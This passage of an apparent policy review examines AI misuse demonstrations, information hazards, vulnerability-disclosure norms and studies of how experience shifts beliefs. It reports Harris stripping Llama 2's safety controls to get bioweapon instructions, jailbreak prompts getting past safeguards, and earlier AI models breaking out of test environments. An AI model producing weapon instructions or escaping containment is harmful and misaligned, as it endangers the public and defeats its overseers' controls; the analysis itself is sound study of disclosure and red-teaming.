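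Tests that compare the models with human experts are less dramatic but give viewers more evidence. In one study that the Times described, ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols. But Epoch AI, a research group, questioned one such test because a real attacker could look up the correct public protocol, and found that many questions in another resembled a science quiz.

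Knowledgeable people do change their minds about these risks. Perrigo (2025), in *In the Loop*, reported on a study in which top experts said that recent advances in AI could have made human-caused pandemics five times more likely than a year earlier. According to Perrigo, chatbots could now give amateur biologists accurate advice when something went wrong in the lab. Someone who thought the lack of such advice was holding amateurs back would have good reason to raise their estimate of the risk, even if a page of instructions had not impressed them.

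### The exchange at the Senate forum

Both objections came up on 13 September 2023, when more than 20 technology executives, researchers and campaigners met senators behind closed doors. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, said that his team had removed the safety controls from Llama 2, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, with $800 and a few hours of work. He said the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to two people cited by Press Herald.

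Zuckerberg (2023) had agreed in his prepared remarks that day, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, that Congress should engage with AI to support both innovation and safeguards. In his retort, he disputed that the instructions made any difference, not that the model had produced them. People familiar with Meta later made a similar argument to reporters, saying that any language model above a certain size would do the same unless its makers held it back. This is a real example of Byrnes's knowledgeable sceptic, who would have expected the result.

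Accounts conflict on how the room received the exchange. One senator remembered it as one of the few moments that made people sit up, though the meeting then moved directly to the next speaker. According to Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, which relays a Politico report, Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search while the audience laughed. An anonymous official told Politico that "it wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Two senators recalled that Zuckerberg mentioned YouTube, and that Harris replied that no such guides came up there and that Llama 2's were more detailed anyway. All of these witnesses were anonymous, and none described the model running in the room, so the senators were apparently judging Harris's description of a demonstration.

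One online critic argued against Harris that Llama 2's instructions were either wrong or so widely available that even a weaker model had learned them. The critic noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told Congress that summer that AI tools could fill in some of the missing steps towards a biological weapon, but only "incompletely and unreliably", and that Anthropic's models were much better than Llama 2. Another commenter replied that a model can be dangerous without revealing anything secret, because it saves people the work of piecing together instructions from different places and deciding which strangers on internet forums to believe.

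That reply identifies what Zuckerberg's retort left out. Finding a document takes one search, but a beginner may not know which document to look for or whether to trust it. To show whether Llama 2 made a difference, Harris or Zuckerberg would have needed to compare people using the model with people using only a search engine.

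## The dispute over publishing the details

Zuckerberg's reply to Harris, that anyone could find the information on the internet, can also be used to defend demonstrations against the charge that they help criminals. If a method is already public, showing it again should do no harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had rejected this reasoning twelve years earlier in *Information Hazards* (2011), which classifies the ways true information can lead to harm. Several of his types apply to demonstrations.

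A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in a demonstration, the instructions for causing harm. The attack plan that a staffer read on a laptop at NCITE's session was a data hazard if it would have worked.

An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even when it is shared without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Proof that something is possible also helps, because the developer no longer has to worry about spending years on a dead end. A demonstration still provides this proof when its organisers leave out the instructions, since the proof is what the audience came to see.

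An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for a good one. A briefing on the most dangerous things a chatbot can do shortens that search. News stories about uncensored models, which anyone can download, pose this kind of hazard.

Bostrom also describes an evocation hazard, in which a vivid presentation triggers a mental process that dry prose would not. Hansen values vividness in a demonstration. A demonstration that makes fraud feel more real to a legislator might also make it feel more feasible to someone tempted to try it, though Bostrom offers no evidence on how often this happens.

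Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should keep quiet. Clumsy attempts at secrecy often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable. Peter Wright's book *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom also doesn't weigh the harms of sharing information against the benefits, so an organiser can use his typology to decide what to check before a demonstration, but not whether to hold it.

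### The argument from computer security

People who look for flaws in software have argued for decades about publishing what they find, and many favour openness. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading a stranger's email. The company that makes the software, usually called the vendor, can fix the flaw with an update called a patch. Whoever finds the flaw has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them, and when.

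In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that secrecy makes sense only if hackers can't find flaws on their own and companies will pay to fix flaws that are kept secret. He thought neither was true. He argued that companies treat a flaw mainly as a publicity problem because it hurts their customers much more than it hurts them.

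Schneier supports this with a short history. Researchers used to report flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but held back the details, and companies called the flaws "theoretical". Companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. Schneier admits that criminals then learn of a flaw at the same time as everyone else, but he thinks the benefits usually far outweigh this. He gives no figures for how quickly companies fixed flaws or how many attacks followed publication.

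CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines full disclosure and compromises between it and silence. CERT/CC describes itself as the world's oldest coordinator of vulnerability reports. In full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything immediately, including a working example of the attack, and gives the vendor less than a day's warning or none. In delayed disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first and sets a deadline for going public. Many people call this "responsible disclosure", a term CERT/CC considers too vague. In coordinated disclosure, which CERT/CC prefers, the researcher and the vendor negotiate a date and publish together, usually without the working example. If they can't agree on a date, the researcher may publish everything anyway.

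Schneier likes the idea of giving vendors a head start, but he thinks it works only because researchers will otherwise publish. Without that threat, he expects vendors to go back to ignoring reports.

A private demonstration avoids one problem in Schneier's account, which is that vendors could dismiss a flaw as theoretical because researchers had announced it without proof. Congressional staff who watch a chatbot answer a dangerous request have seen proof, and they can leave without learning the method. But people outside the room still have no proof. Google complained that it could not verify CivAI's biology results without seeing the research. Schneier's vendors gave similar replies, but Google's complaint was also fair.

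### When publication favours attackers

AI researchers took up many of these arguments in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model for generating fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat and prepare for it. Two master's students at Brown University made their own copy of GPT-2 and released it to show that holding the model back was futile. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models weren't dangerous, but when his own team published one, he argued that the dangers were a reason for openness.

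Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that lessons from software may not apply to AI. They ask whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge without publication, whether each side can use it, and whether there is a fix that works and spreads quickly.

Publishing a method doesn't help attackers who would have found it anyway or who can't follow it. It most helps people who are skilled enough to use the method but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". In an invented example, 2% of beginners, 50% of trained technicians and 95% of experts could use a published method, while 0%, 10% and 90% of these groups would have worked it out for themselves. Publication then enables an additional 2% of beginners, 40% of technicians and 5% of experts. This illustrates why the danger may come mainly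 from people with intermediate skill.

The zone also depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific insight helps capable people who would not have thought of it. Code helps less capable people, and an easy-to-use tool helps people with hardly any skill. Chatbots have probably changed the zone since 2020. A chatbot that explains each step lets less skilled people use a published method, but it also lets more people find the method without the publication.

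Defenders gain from a publication only if it tells them something new and they can act on it. Large technology companies often know about a threat already. Most legislators don't, but they can't patch software themselves, so how much a demonstration helps them defend against the danger depends on what laws or budgets can do about it.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field can use it, and then everything gets published. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Demonstrators could ask the same question, since each of them can point to others who show similar material.

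### A software flaw, a cloned voice and a pathogen

The case for publishing details is strongest for software flaws. Flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover the same one. The vendor can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Publication tends to help defenders if the vendor has had time to work on a patch beforehand.

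Some flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He was following the customs of his field, but locks can't be fixed by sending out an update, as software can. He acknowledged that the only fully effective remedy was to replace the master-key system, which meant changing locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

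Voice cloning resembles the locks more than the software. In a 2019 case that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, criminals imitated the voice of a company's chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. An automatic detector might have to listen in on calls, would need a lot of computing power and would sometimes flag genuine callers. Fraudsters could also train their software to evade it. People can hang up and call back on a number they know, but every family and company has to learn to do this, and warnings may make them distrust genuine calls.

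These difficulties were a reason to be careful about publishing voice-cloning research in 2020. The case against a demonstration in 2026 is much weaker. Fraudsters can already get the software, so a demonstration could be worthwhile even if it makes the audience only slightly more cautious.

Publishing looks most harmful for a pathogen protocol, the step-by-step instructions for making a dangerous virus. Few attackers could work one out themselves, so publishing it would help more of them. Defenders may have no good response, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe's example is HIV, which still has no vaccine. Knowing how to make a weapon may also do little to protect people from it. They point out that a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A wrong decision about publication also matters more when the possible harm is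 greater.

A demonstration in which a chatbot writes such a protocol contains several pieces of information that shouldn't all be handled the same way. The prompt that got past the safeguards should go to the company first because the company can block it, as it would fix a software flaw, although similar prompts may still work afterwards. The protocol itself can't be patched, so only the few experts who check it need to see it. Legislators need to know that the chatbot complied, and an attacker learns from this mainly that trying is worthwhile. The comparison with software flaws fails for an uncensored model because nobody can recall the copies.

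Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They reason from examples, not counts of attacks. They set aside benefits unrelated to misuse, such as letting outsiders see what AI laboratories are doing, which is the main purpose of a demonstration like CivAI's blackmail display.

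### Shorter deadlines for software flaws

AI has since strengthened the case for publishing software flaws quickly. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and up to 30 more for users to install the patch. In November 2026, Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that the team would publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days after this announcement, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut its own limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027.

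Both teams' main reason is that other people with AI models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of discovering a flaw that a researcher has reported privately. Over three months of secrecy, they have about a 6% chance of finding it. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, they have about a 49% chance over three months, compared with 20% over one month. The longer wait is then more likely to leave users unaware of a flaw that attackers know about.

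The teams disagree about how long to withhold a flaw's details after a patch is available. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out the flaw almost immediately by studying the patch, so withholding the details for longer creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day wait, down from 45, to give users time to install the patch. If Silvanovich is right, this wait protects users only from attackers who take longer to work out the flaw.

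Vendors also warned Project Zero that if it moved too fast, attackers could exploit flaws that vendors had not yet fixed. Vendors might also rush to fix the flaws with deadlines ahead of more serious ones, or decide that the deadlines were impossible and stop trying. Project Zero is phasing in its new limits partly for these reasons.

Google's Project Zero had already tried a compromise. In July 2025 it began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The vendors Schneier described had ignored announcements without details, but Project Zero's gave a date on which the details would follow. A demonstrator who shows a model complying but keeps the prompt secret could likewise give the company a deadline, after which the prompt would be published. That would make sense for a prompt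 the company can block, but not for a pathogen protocol, because no one would have a fix by the deadline.

### What laboratories and biosecurity researchers publish

AI laboratories are more cautious about biology than about software. Their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommended publishing the general methods, main findings and limitations of tests for dangerous biological abilities. It recommended sharing detailed descriptions of possible attacks only with trusted experts and governments, and ways of exploiting a particular model mostly with people who can fix them. Those exploits could be shared more widely after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months.

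The experts the group consulted disagreed about whether laboratories should publish the techniques they use to get the most out of a model during a test. Many wanted them to, because readers can't judge a weak result without knowing how hard the testers tried. Others thought the techniques would help attackers. Some experts also wanted more openness when a company claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim and less should need to be kept secret.

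This advice could distort what the public learns. Under the guidelines, a laboratory may publish a reassuring result in detail but give only an overall risk level for an alarming one. The restriction is sensible for any single result, but a legislator who reads only the published reports will see more evidence of safety than of danger. Demonstrators who pick the most alarming example distort the evidence in the opposite direction. The laboratories also have a commercial interest in deciding which facts about their products are too dangerous to share.

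Companies often omit even information they could safely release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposed a reporting standard because many companies report too little about how they tested for dangerous abilities and what they found. Researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish their results, also risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They therefore often test harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

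The laboratories share more among themselves. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026 and mentions plans for safety resources too sensitive to publish. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The arrangement gets jailbreaks to people who can block them, but it puts no public pressure on a company that doesn't block them, which is a serious weakness by Schneier's reasoning.

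Some biosecurity researchers publish warnings about AI capabilities but withhold details that could help someone misuse them. A team from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the AI company Scale AI tested whether language models help novices with biology tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), they argue that concealing their evidence would "obscure a rapidly changing risk landscape" and hold back the development of safeguards. They published overall results and left out operational details. In Bostrom's terms, they avoided the data hazard and accepted some idea and attention hazard to warn people. The team behind *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risky biology requests, released two example tasks and restricted access to the full set of 107, an approach they describe as accepted practice in the field.

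### Legal protection for outside testers

Withholding details makes the public rely more on independent testers, who can face legal trouble for their work. In July 2026, American and foreign cybersecurity agencies published guidance on working with outside researchers. NSA (2026) called a well-run programme for receiving their reports "essential" for any supplier committed to its customers' security. The guidance includes safe-harbour language, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's weekly bulletin on rules affecting security researchers. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules.

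Researchers want firmer protection than a company's promise. American copyright law restricts breaking the digital locks on software, and an exemption for good-faith security research must be renewed every three years. In September 2026, four petitions for renewal were before the Copyright Office, one of them from Blaze, the researcher who had annoyed the locksmiths, and his colleague Steven Bellovin. In Britain, members of the House of Lords from several parties proposed that the government report on whether security researchers need a legal defence under the Computer Misuse Act. Both efforts concern security research in general, and neither would clearly protect someone who gets a chatbot to produce forbidden text to show to a legislator.

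Access is a separate problem. In early September 2026, OpenAI and Google limited their strongest hacking tools to vetted people and organisations, and neither published its vetting criteria. *Policy Pulse* objected that this shuts out independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software. Anthropic had meanwhile paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, after earlier models broke out of their test environments. It now requires outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to work in a tightly sealed environment with no internet access by default.

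More testing also creates work for the people who read the results, and openness helps defenders less when they have to spend their time dismissing false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, found that only one of five vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos identified was valid.

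## Does experiencing a danger change beliefs more than being told about it?

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to either a demonstration of AI misuse or a briefing on the same facts and then compared their beliefs.

A few studies come close to testing this. *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) compared an interactive map of the uses of facial recognition with another display of AI incidents. The 140 participants found the map easier to use and more balanced, but the study was about the tool's design, not changes in belief. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial in June 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in which they planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics topic. None of the participants would operate an AI system or be targeted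 by one.

The rest of the evidence comes from simulated disasters, everyday use of ChatGPT, and warnings in words.

### Writing oneself into a disaster

The closest experiments used AI to make people imagine a danger in their own lives, though the danger was not AI. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants first fill in a form about their circumstances. Language models then write an opening scene, predict how the danger would affect the participant, and sketch a plot. The participant continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. The writing takes six or seven minutes.

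In the first experiment (1,007 people), the personalised story had the participant waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the second (894 people), the story had a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the participant's day. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the same topic, and the other used the same writing tool for something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers then asked participants how close the issue felt and what they thought about policy. The table gives the advantage of the personalised story over each comparison group, in standard deviations (SD).

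| Outcome | Against reading a story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: felt closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: felt closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

This is good evidence for the demonstrators' claim that personal experience makes a danger feel closer. But reading an ordinary story, the same for everyone, had more than half the effect of the personalised simulation. The difference between the two columns shows that readers felt closer to the issue than people who wrote about something unrelated, by about 0.44 SD for science funding and 0.52 SD for satellites.

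The comparison with readers is also not quite fair in the first experiment. The readers' story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, while the writers imagined a funding cut delaying their own care. One of the two closeness questions was whether participants could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding might affect them personally, which the writers had just spent six minutes doing. The satellite experiment is a better test because its readers also learned how an attack would disrupt everyday life.

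Attitudes are harder to explain. These experiments allow a rough check on the demonstrators' claim that closeness leads to support for action. In the satellite experiment, each extra SD of closeness went with about 0.62 SD more support for satellite security. Multiplying this by the 0.38 SD gain in closeness gives

0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 0.24 SD,

which is also what the researchers estimated for this route. The whole effect was 0.54 SD, so more than half of it came some other way. Participants may simply have learned something. In their comments, about a third of those who said what had worked described discovering how much of daily life depends on satellites, particularly card and phone payments. A good briefing can teach that as well.

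The science-funding result fits the theory less well. Compared with unrelated writing, the simulation raised closeness by 0.80 SD, and the researchers estimated that this should have raised support by 0.33 SD. Support rose by only 0.10 SD, which could be due to chance. Either something else about the exercise reduced support, or closeness increases support less than the correlation suggests. The second explanation is quite possible, because people who already care about science probably feel closer to it and want more money for it, and the researchers could not assign closeness at random.

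Ashkinaze and colleagues think the two topics differed because people had already made up their minds about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in views on it as in views on satellite security. But they also changed the questions between the experiments. One of the two "policy attitudes" questions in the science study asked how much the participant had personally benefited from American science, which is not really a policy question.

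Some participants found their scenarios hard to believe, as sceptics at a demonstration might. Some didn't believe a wait could last 14 months, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they forgot about the policy. About 13% of the science participants who described something that hadn't worked had this last problem. A legislator who hears a clone of their own voice might likewise focus on their own risk of being impersonated rather than on the bill.

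### What people learn from ordinary use

Experience can also make people less worried. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

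People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, even though they had just watched ChatGPT do office work.

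They did become more supportive of government help with retraining, a result that the published version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), emphasises. The researchers suggest that people expected to do well out of AI themselves but thought others might not. If so, experience can increase support for government action even when people don't feel personally threatened. Demonstrators who put the viewer's own face on the screen may be overlooking viewers' concern for other people.

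All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used them. Leaving out the frequent users made little difference to the results. A more serious limitation is the experiment's age. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) reports the researchers' warning that ChatGPT was new in mid-2023 and that workers may feel more at risk as companies adopt more powerful systems. Attitudes in the wider population may also have moved the other way. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports that acceptance of AI fell in Switzerland between surveys taken before and after ChatGPT's arrival. This doesn't contradict the British experiment, because two surveys can't separate the effect of using chatbots from the effect of reading about them.

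Another field experiment compared experience with information directly, though not in a demonstration. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes how Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 online workers and gave them either the better-paid task most workers wanted or a worse one. Some learned that an algorithm had assigned their task, and others that a human manager had. Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, so they noticed how they had been assigned. Yet neither a good nor a bad experience with the algorithm changed their views on whether governments should use AI in areas such as policing and welfare.

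Reading did change their views. As part of the job, workers classified short expert comments about either the benefits of AI, its risks, or fashion. Several days later, in a survey that seemed to come from somebody else, those who had read about risks were 8 percentage points less likely than the fashion readers to want AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who had read about benefits were 12 points more likely to want it. Views on parole and restraining orders barely changed.

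Being told changed beliefs more than experiencing did, which seems to count against demonstrations, but the two treatments also differed in content. The expert comments were about AI's effects on society, which was also the survey's topic, while an algorithm's decision about a small online job has little to do with food stamps. A demonstration of voice cloning before a vote on voice-cloning fraud would be much more relevant to the question at hand.

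People can also notice dangers more without becoming more worried about them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that points out possible harms while people use a chatbot. Of 45 participants, 44 said it had made them more aware of potential harms, and 38 said they had become more cautious while still finding AI useful. Their concern about individual risks, measured before and after they used the tool, did not change significantly, though a study this small could have missed a modest change. Even so, audience members asked whether a demonstration raised their awareness will almost certainly say yes, and the demonstrator will learn little from that about what they now believe.

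### Warnings in words

Even brief written warnings can change beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Each participant in the main groups saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

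The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes, and the researchers found no consistent sign that concern about one reduced concern about the other. So when organisations like CivAI demonstrate fraud in one session and blackmail by an AI in another, the second session probably won't undo the effect of the first.

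These figures don't show whether headlines work better or worse than demonstrations, because they are in points on a scale rather than standard deviations, and the comparison group read nothing. Still, a demonstration ought to change beliefs more than the headlines did, because a page of headlines costs almost nothing.

Changing a belief is different from getting someone to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers argue that people push away reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations and wanted messages that would build pressure for regulation,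 so they tested what motivates people, not what is true. Their explanation goes a little further than the evidence. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants' views moved towards the existential headlines rather than away from them, though probably not far enough to make them campaign.

A good talk can change beliefs too. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. The event included no demonstrations. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people whose two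 surveys they could match.

The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, mostly because the survey used wide answer ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

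Estimates rose most among newcomers. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's fell. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, it rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. The groups had started with similar estimates, so greater initial worry doesn't explain why the experts' estimates didn't rise.

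There was no control group, and people who choose to attend a talk with that title are not typical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Some attendees may also have given higher numbers out of politeness, though the survey was anonymous. The speaker also helped write up the results. Confidence rose along with the estimates, most of all among newcomers. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but it could equally mean that people had heard one side argued well. The survey can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows the right answer.

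### Fear and something to do about it

Health researchers have for decades studied fear appeals, which are frightening messages that describe a threat and usually recommend a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. On average, fear appeals improved a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 SD over the comparison groups. They worked better when the message also told people that they could act against the threat and that doing so would help. The review found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

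An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), also found that strong fear worked best together with a strong message about what to do. But strong fear with a weak message produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject or resenting the warning. The two reviews are compatible, because someone can resent a warning about smoking and still end up slightly more inclined to quit.

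A voice-cloning demonstration can easily include a remedy, such as agreeing a code word with family. A remedy is much harder to offer when the demonstration shows a chatbot explaining how to make a biological weapon. A legislator can at least support a bill, but a member of the public can do nothing except perhaps write to a representative. The fear-appeal research therefore suggests that the most alarming demonstrations could be the least useful for the general public.

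Demonstrations meant to engage the public may also leave people politically resigned. According to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*, researchers in Munich and Vienna found that people who come to see AI as destroying jobs become less satisfied with democracy and take less part in debates about future technology.

Attitudes are also easier to change than intentions or behavior. A review of 54 articles on vaccination, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts with and without a frightening message about tetanus and found no difference in uptake.

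*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* (Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022) describes a fear-appeal experiment that isolated something very close to the "hands-on" element. Some students made the main character's choices in an interactive story about excessive drinking. Others went through a story with matching content but had no control over the outcome. Among the 123 students in the final analysis, control made no difference to their confidence that they could drink less or to their intention to do so.

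That result has two weaknesses. With about 60 students in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.35 SD either way, so the study could have missed a useful effect. The students also weren't randomly assigned to have control or not, because the researchers needed the first group's choices to build the matching stories and so filled that group first. Still, the matched story is a better comparison than earlier ones, such as a game against a brochure, which differ in far more than who makes the choices.

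The results from the simulated disasters suggest something similar. Participants who felt more in control of their story hardly differed from the others in how close the issue felt, and their attitudes did not differ measurably. Seeing oneself in the story seems to matter more than controlling it. If that holds for AI misuse, letting legislators type their own questions into a laptop may be no more persuasive than showing them a well-chosen recording.

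### Why the results point in different directions

Differences in what people experienced explain much of the disagreement. The ChatGPT users in Britain experienced a helpful assistant and concluded that AI was helpful, while the writers in the satellite study experienced a disaster and concluded that disasters deserved more attention. Both groups generalised from their particular experience, so neither result shows that hands-on experience in general reassures or alarms people.

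Prior familiarity explains some of the rest. In the science-funding experiment, among the 488 people who rated their familiarity with the subject at 1 or 2 out of 7, the simulation raised closeness by 0.55 SD more than the readers' story did, and attitudes by 0.32 SD more. Among the others, the gain in closeness was 0.16 SD and attitudes hardly changed. The satellite experiment showed a similar tendency, but the difference between newcomers and others was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing. In the Harvard audience, newcomers also responded more, though there was no simulation. So familiarity probably affects how people respond to any new message, whether they experience it or hear it.

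This makes a demonstration more promising for a new member of Congress than for a committee's technology specialist. It also means that a demonstration can lose its effect over time. A 2026 audience may learn nothing new from a voice clone that astonished people in early 2024, and the next demonstrator would then need something more alarming to get the same reaction. But people can know about a danger without having felt it, as Krietzberg's reaction showed, and none of these experiments measured fear in people who, like him, already knew the facts.

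None of these studies measured effects months later, though a bill usually takes months. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the writing, and the Harvard survey came at the end of the event. Margalit and Raviv waited four to seven days and still found an effect of information. After six months, the satellite study's 0.54 SD effect on attitudes would be less than 0.01 SD if it halved every month, but 0.27 SD if it halved every six months. The published results are compatible with either rate.

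People may remember a clone of their own voice long after they have forgotten a memo, because the clone is more vivid. If so, demonstrations have an advantage that a survey taken as people leave the room would not detect. But the fright may also fade in a few days while people still remember the facts in the memo. The existing experiments don't show which happens.

### An experiment that would isolate the hands-on element

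Voice-cloning fraud would be a good subject for such an experiment, because a simulation is harmless and participants can do something about the danger. Researchers would randomly assign them to six groups.

| Group | Whose voice the software clones | Who chooses what the clone says |
|---|---|---|
| Target and operator | The participant's | The participant |
| Target only | The participant's | An earlier participant |
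| Operator only | A stranger's | The participant |
| Watcher | A stranger's | An earlier participant |
| Reader | A stranger's, in a written transcript | An earlier participant |
| Control | Nobody's | Nobody |

The first five groups would get the same page of facts about how common the fraud is, how often cloning fails and how to protect oneself. The control group would read about something unrelated. To avoid the weakness in the drinking study, the researchers would first record sessions with people who take no further part, and use the choices from those sessions for everyone who doesn't make their own. They could then run all six groups at the same time.

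The comparisons follow from the table. Watchers against readers shows what it adds to hear the thing happen instead of reading about it. The two groups who hear their own voice, against the two who hear a stranger's, show the effect of being the target. The two groups who choose the words, against the two who don't, show the effect of operating the system. The last comparison is

effect of operating = average of the two operator groups − average of the two matching groups without control.

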